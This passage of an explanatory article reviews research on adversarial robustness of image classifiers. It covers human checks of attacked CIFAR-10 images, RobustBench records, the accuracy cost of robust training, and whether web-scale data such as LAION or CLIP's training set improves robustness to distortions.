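To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer clearly fitted. Some looked convincingly like another class. If people could correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

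This was a very small study by people who had a stake in the answer, and the agreement between the two 90% figures could be partly luck. But if the result holds, some of the remaining error isn't due to missing knowledge. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so much that people can no longer recognise it, more training images won't make the picture less ambiguous. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy was 79.5% and the estimate for people was 96.5%, so most of the network's errors were still on pictures that people could recognise.

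Progress on RobustBench, the main public ranking, has since stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 robust models listed there and found none newer than 2024. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset as of July 2026, next to the best ordinary network.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
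| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 record is only 1.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result. A network of the same design, modified after training, set the record, so the gain probably didn't come from more images. Accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. A shortage of data for each class could explain this, although a hundred classes are harder to tell apart anyway.

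Making networks robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Differences in design explain part of the gap in the last two columns, but Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Does web-scale training extend coverage?

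Most large vision models train on images from the web, without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them on changes that leave the object recognisable, including geometric patterns laid over the photo, blur, and artistic versions of the object. These tests are easier than a worst-case search because the changes were not tailored to each model.

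The share of correct answers that the changes overturned fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with a tenfold increase in training images. At that rate, it would fall from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so some of the 3.2-point drop may be due to their size.

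The choice of images also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model had the best result, 10.3%. The SigLIP models came close, but they had about 155 times as much training data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to the careful selection of its training images.

They also trained a standard network on photographs covered with geometric patterns. It learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours, a difference that would have been hard to predict from the number of images.

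Web-trained models may also do well on robustness tests simply because they have already learned from blurred and compressed photographs. ImageNet-C, a standard test, alters photographs with blur, noise, compression and similar effects. These were unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, but *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images are easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web.

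They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The table shows how accurately one large web-trained model chose among 16 classes, averaged over five strengths of distortion, before and after further training on images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
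| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Training on the right distortions closed much of the gap. This improvement shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them, and that the model had not learned to use it from the web images.

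Even without that training, the best web-trained models of the 58 models tested matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions. The volunteers saw each image for only 2.5 seconds and might have done better with more time. Still, the best models had learned something that carried over to images unlike those in their training data.

Two experiments help separate these explanations by removing images from CLIP's training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed every image that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own photographs do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still did far better on unfamiliar images than ImageNet-trained models with similar accuracy on ordinary test images. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't explain most of CLIP's success.

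*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead trained CLIP only on natural photographs and tested it on renditions, such as drawings and paintings. It was much less accurate on these than models trained on equally large samples of web images, roughly 8% to 14% of which were renditions. The gap remained at every training set size tested, so adding more photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions.

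These results are consistent with each other if CLIP can generalise from some drawings to quite different ones but much less well from photographs to drawings. If so, web-scale training helps a model classify more kinds of image mainly by including examples of them. It would help least with kinds that are rare online, such as the handwritten ana signs in Bangladeshi land records.
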